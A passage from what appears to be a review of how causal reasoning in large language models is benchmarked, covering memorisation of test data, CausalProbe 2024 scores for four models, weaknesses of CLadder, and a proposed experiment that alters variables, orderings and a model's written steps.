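It is less clear how far this extends to new cases. Kıcıman and colleagues themselves found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised much or all of the Tübingen collection of causes and effects, as Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) report in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*. Kıcıman and colleagues also found that GPT models beat earlier methods on counterfactual questions, but Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) note in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* that these questions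 usually have a single premise and ask what would have happened without it.

Later evidence suggests that models can use general knowledge without having memorised a particular graph. *DMCD* (2026), which combines language models with statistical tests to find causal graphs, checked whether its model was recalling the known graph of a chemical plant, and concluded that the model relied on the meaning of the variables' names and descriptions. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models were no better at causal questions about texts from their training data than about unseen ones, though the training texts may have appeared too rarely for the models to memorise them.

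### Questions from fresh news

Chi and colleagues tried to rule out answers recalled from training data by building CausalProbe 2024 from BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. The training data of the four models they tested ended between September 2021 and August 2023. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate an easy and a hard set of 3,461 questions each, which ask for the cause or effect of something in a short passage. The wrong options in the hard set include invented causes and effects.

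The table compares these sets with three older tests. It shows the percentage of correct answers without a request for steps.

| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalNet | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 68.4 | 67.3 | 61.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7 | 77.8 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8 | 81.4 | 89.7 | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 69.2 |

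Claude 3 Opus scored 30 points lower on CausalProbe's hard set than on COPA, and all four models scored 6 to 10 points lower on the easy set than on e-CARE. With replies limited to 128 tokens, chain-of-thought prompting changed the CausalProbe scores by between −0.8 and +2.0 points. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge and cannot derive new knowledge by genuine reasoning.

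The drop is real, but freshness may not be the cause. The easy and hard sets come from the same articles, yet scores on them differ by 5 to 7 points, so how the questions are written can change scores almost as much as switching from e-CARE to the easy set does. Some questions may also be faulty. At least two of three volunteers gave the official answer for 89% of a sample of 260 hard questions.

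The statistical check does not show that the new text was unfamiliar to the models. It assumes that unfamiliar text contains more words to which the model assigns low probability. For Llama 3 8B, the average negative log-probability of the least likely fifth of words was 12.2 for COPA and 7.3 for the easy set. Lower values mean more predictable words, so the new text looks more familiar than COPA by this measure. The publication dates are better evidence, but they cannot rule out that the models were trained on text about similar events.

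### What a good test needs

Yang and colleagues reviewed 39 datasets and tasks and proposed four criteria for a good causal test. It should contain questions about interventions or counterfactuals, allow open-ended answers, let researchers add factors while keeping the same causal structure, and use fictional or uninformative content so that a model cannot look up the answer. They consider these criteria desirable, though not all necessary.

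Yang and colleagues call CLadder perhaps the most advanced causal test available at the time, but it only partly meets the criteria. It covers interventions and counterfactuals, but its answers are mostly yes or no. Its situations have at most four variables, which leaves little room to make the questions harder. Its stories use real-world terms, which may let a model rely on memory. The prompts tell the model to imagine a self-contained world, but Yang and colleagues note that it may not do so.

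They also treat CLadder mainly as a test of finding the causal graph, although its questions already describe the graph. A model should therefore not need to recall which way the graph's arrows point, but recent models did almost as well when Clarke and colleagues deleted the description.

The four criteria don't cover CLadder's biggest weakness, which is that many of its questions can be answered with a simple rule that Clarke and colleagues found. A good test must also rule out such shortcuts and mark answers correctly. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) found that when models answer CLadder questions with a formula, simple scoring can reject a correct formula because it looks different from the official one, so scores can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

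### Separating memory, shortcuts and calculation

A better experiment would change one part of a problem at a time. In *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, Shrestha, Malberg and Groh partly do this by testing models on CLadder questions whose causal links agree with common sense, contradict it or make no sense. Renaming variables serves a similar purpose, but a model that uses a shortcut could pass both tests.

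The medical example shows what else to change. Reversing the arrow between severity and treatment turns a benefit of 10 points into a harm of 14, with the same table of patients. The three ways of answering should respond differently:

| Change to the problem | Memory | Shortcut in the wording | Calculation from the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names for the variables | less accurate | same answer | same answer |
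| Same facts in a different order | same answer | answer may change | same answer |
| Arrow from treatment to severity | same answer | same answer, unless the shortcut uses the arrow | changes from +10 to −14 points |

Researchers would need many new graphs and numbers, so that models could not learn the changes themselves as a pattern.

This would show whether a model uses the premises, but not whether it uses its written steps. Researchers could test that by letting it calculate the recovery rates of 0.70 with treatment and 0.60 without, then changing the 0.70 to 0.55 in its written steps and making it answer immediately. A model that relies on its steps should now say that treatment lowers recovery by 5 points. If the variables have invented names and the model still says that treatment raises recovery by 10 points, it has probably calculated the answer from the premises without using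 the altered step.
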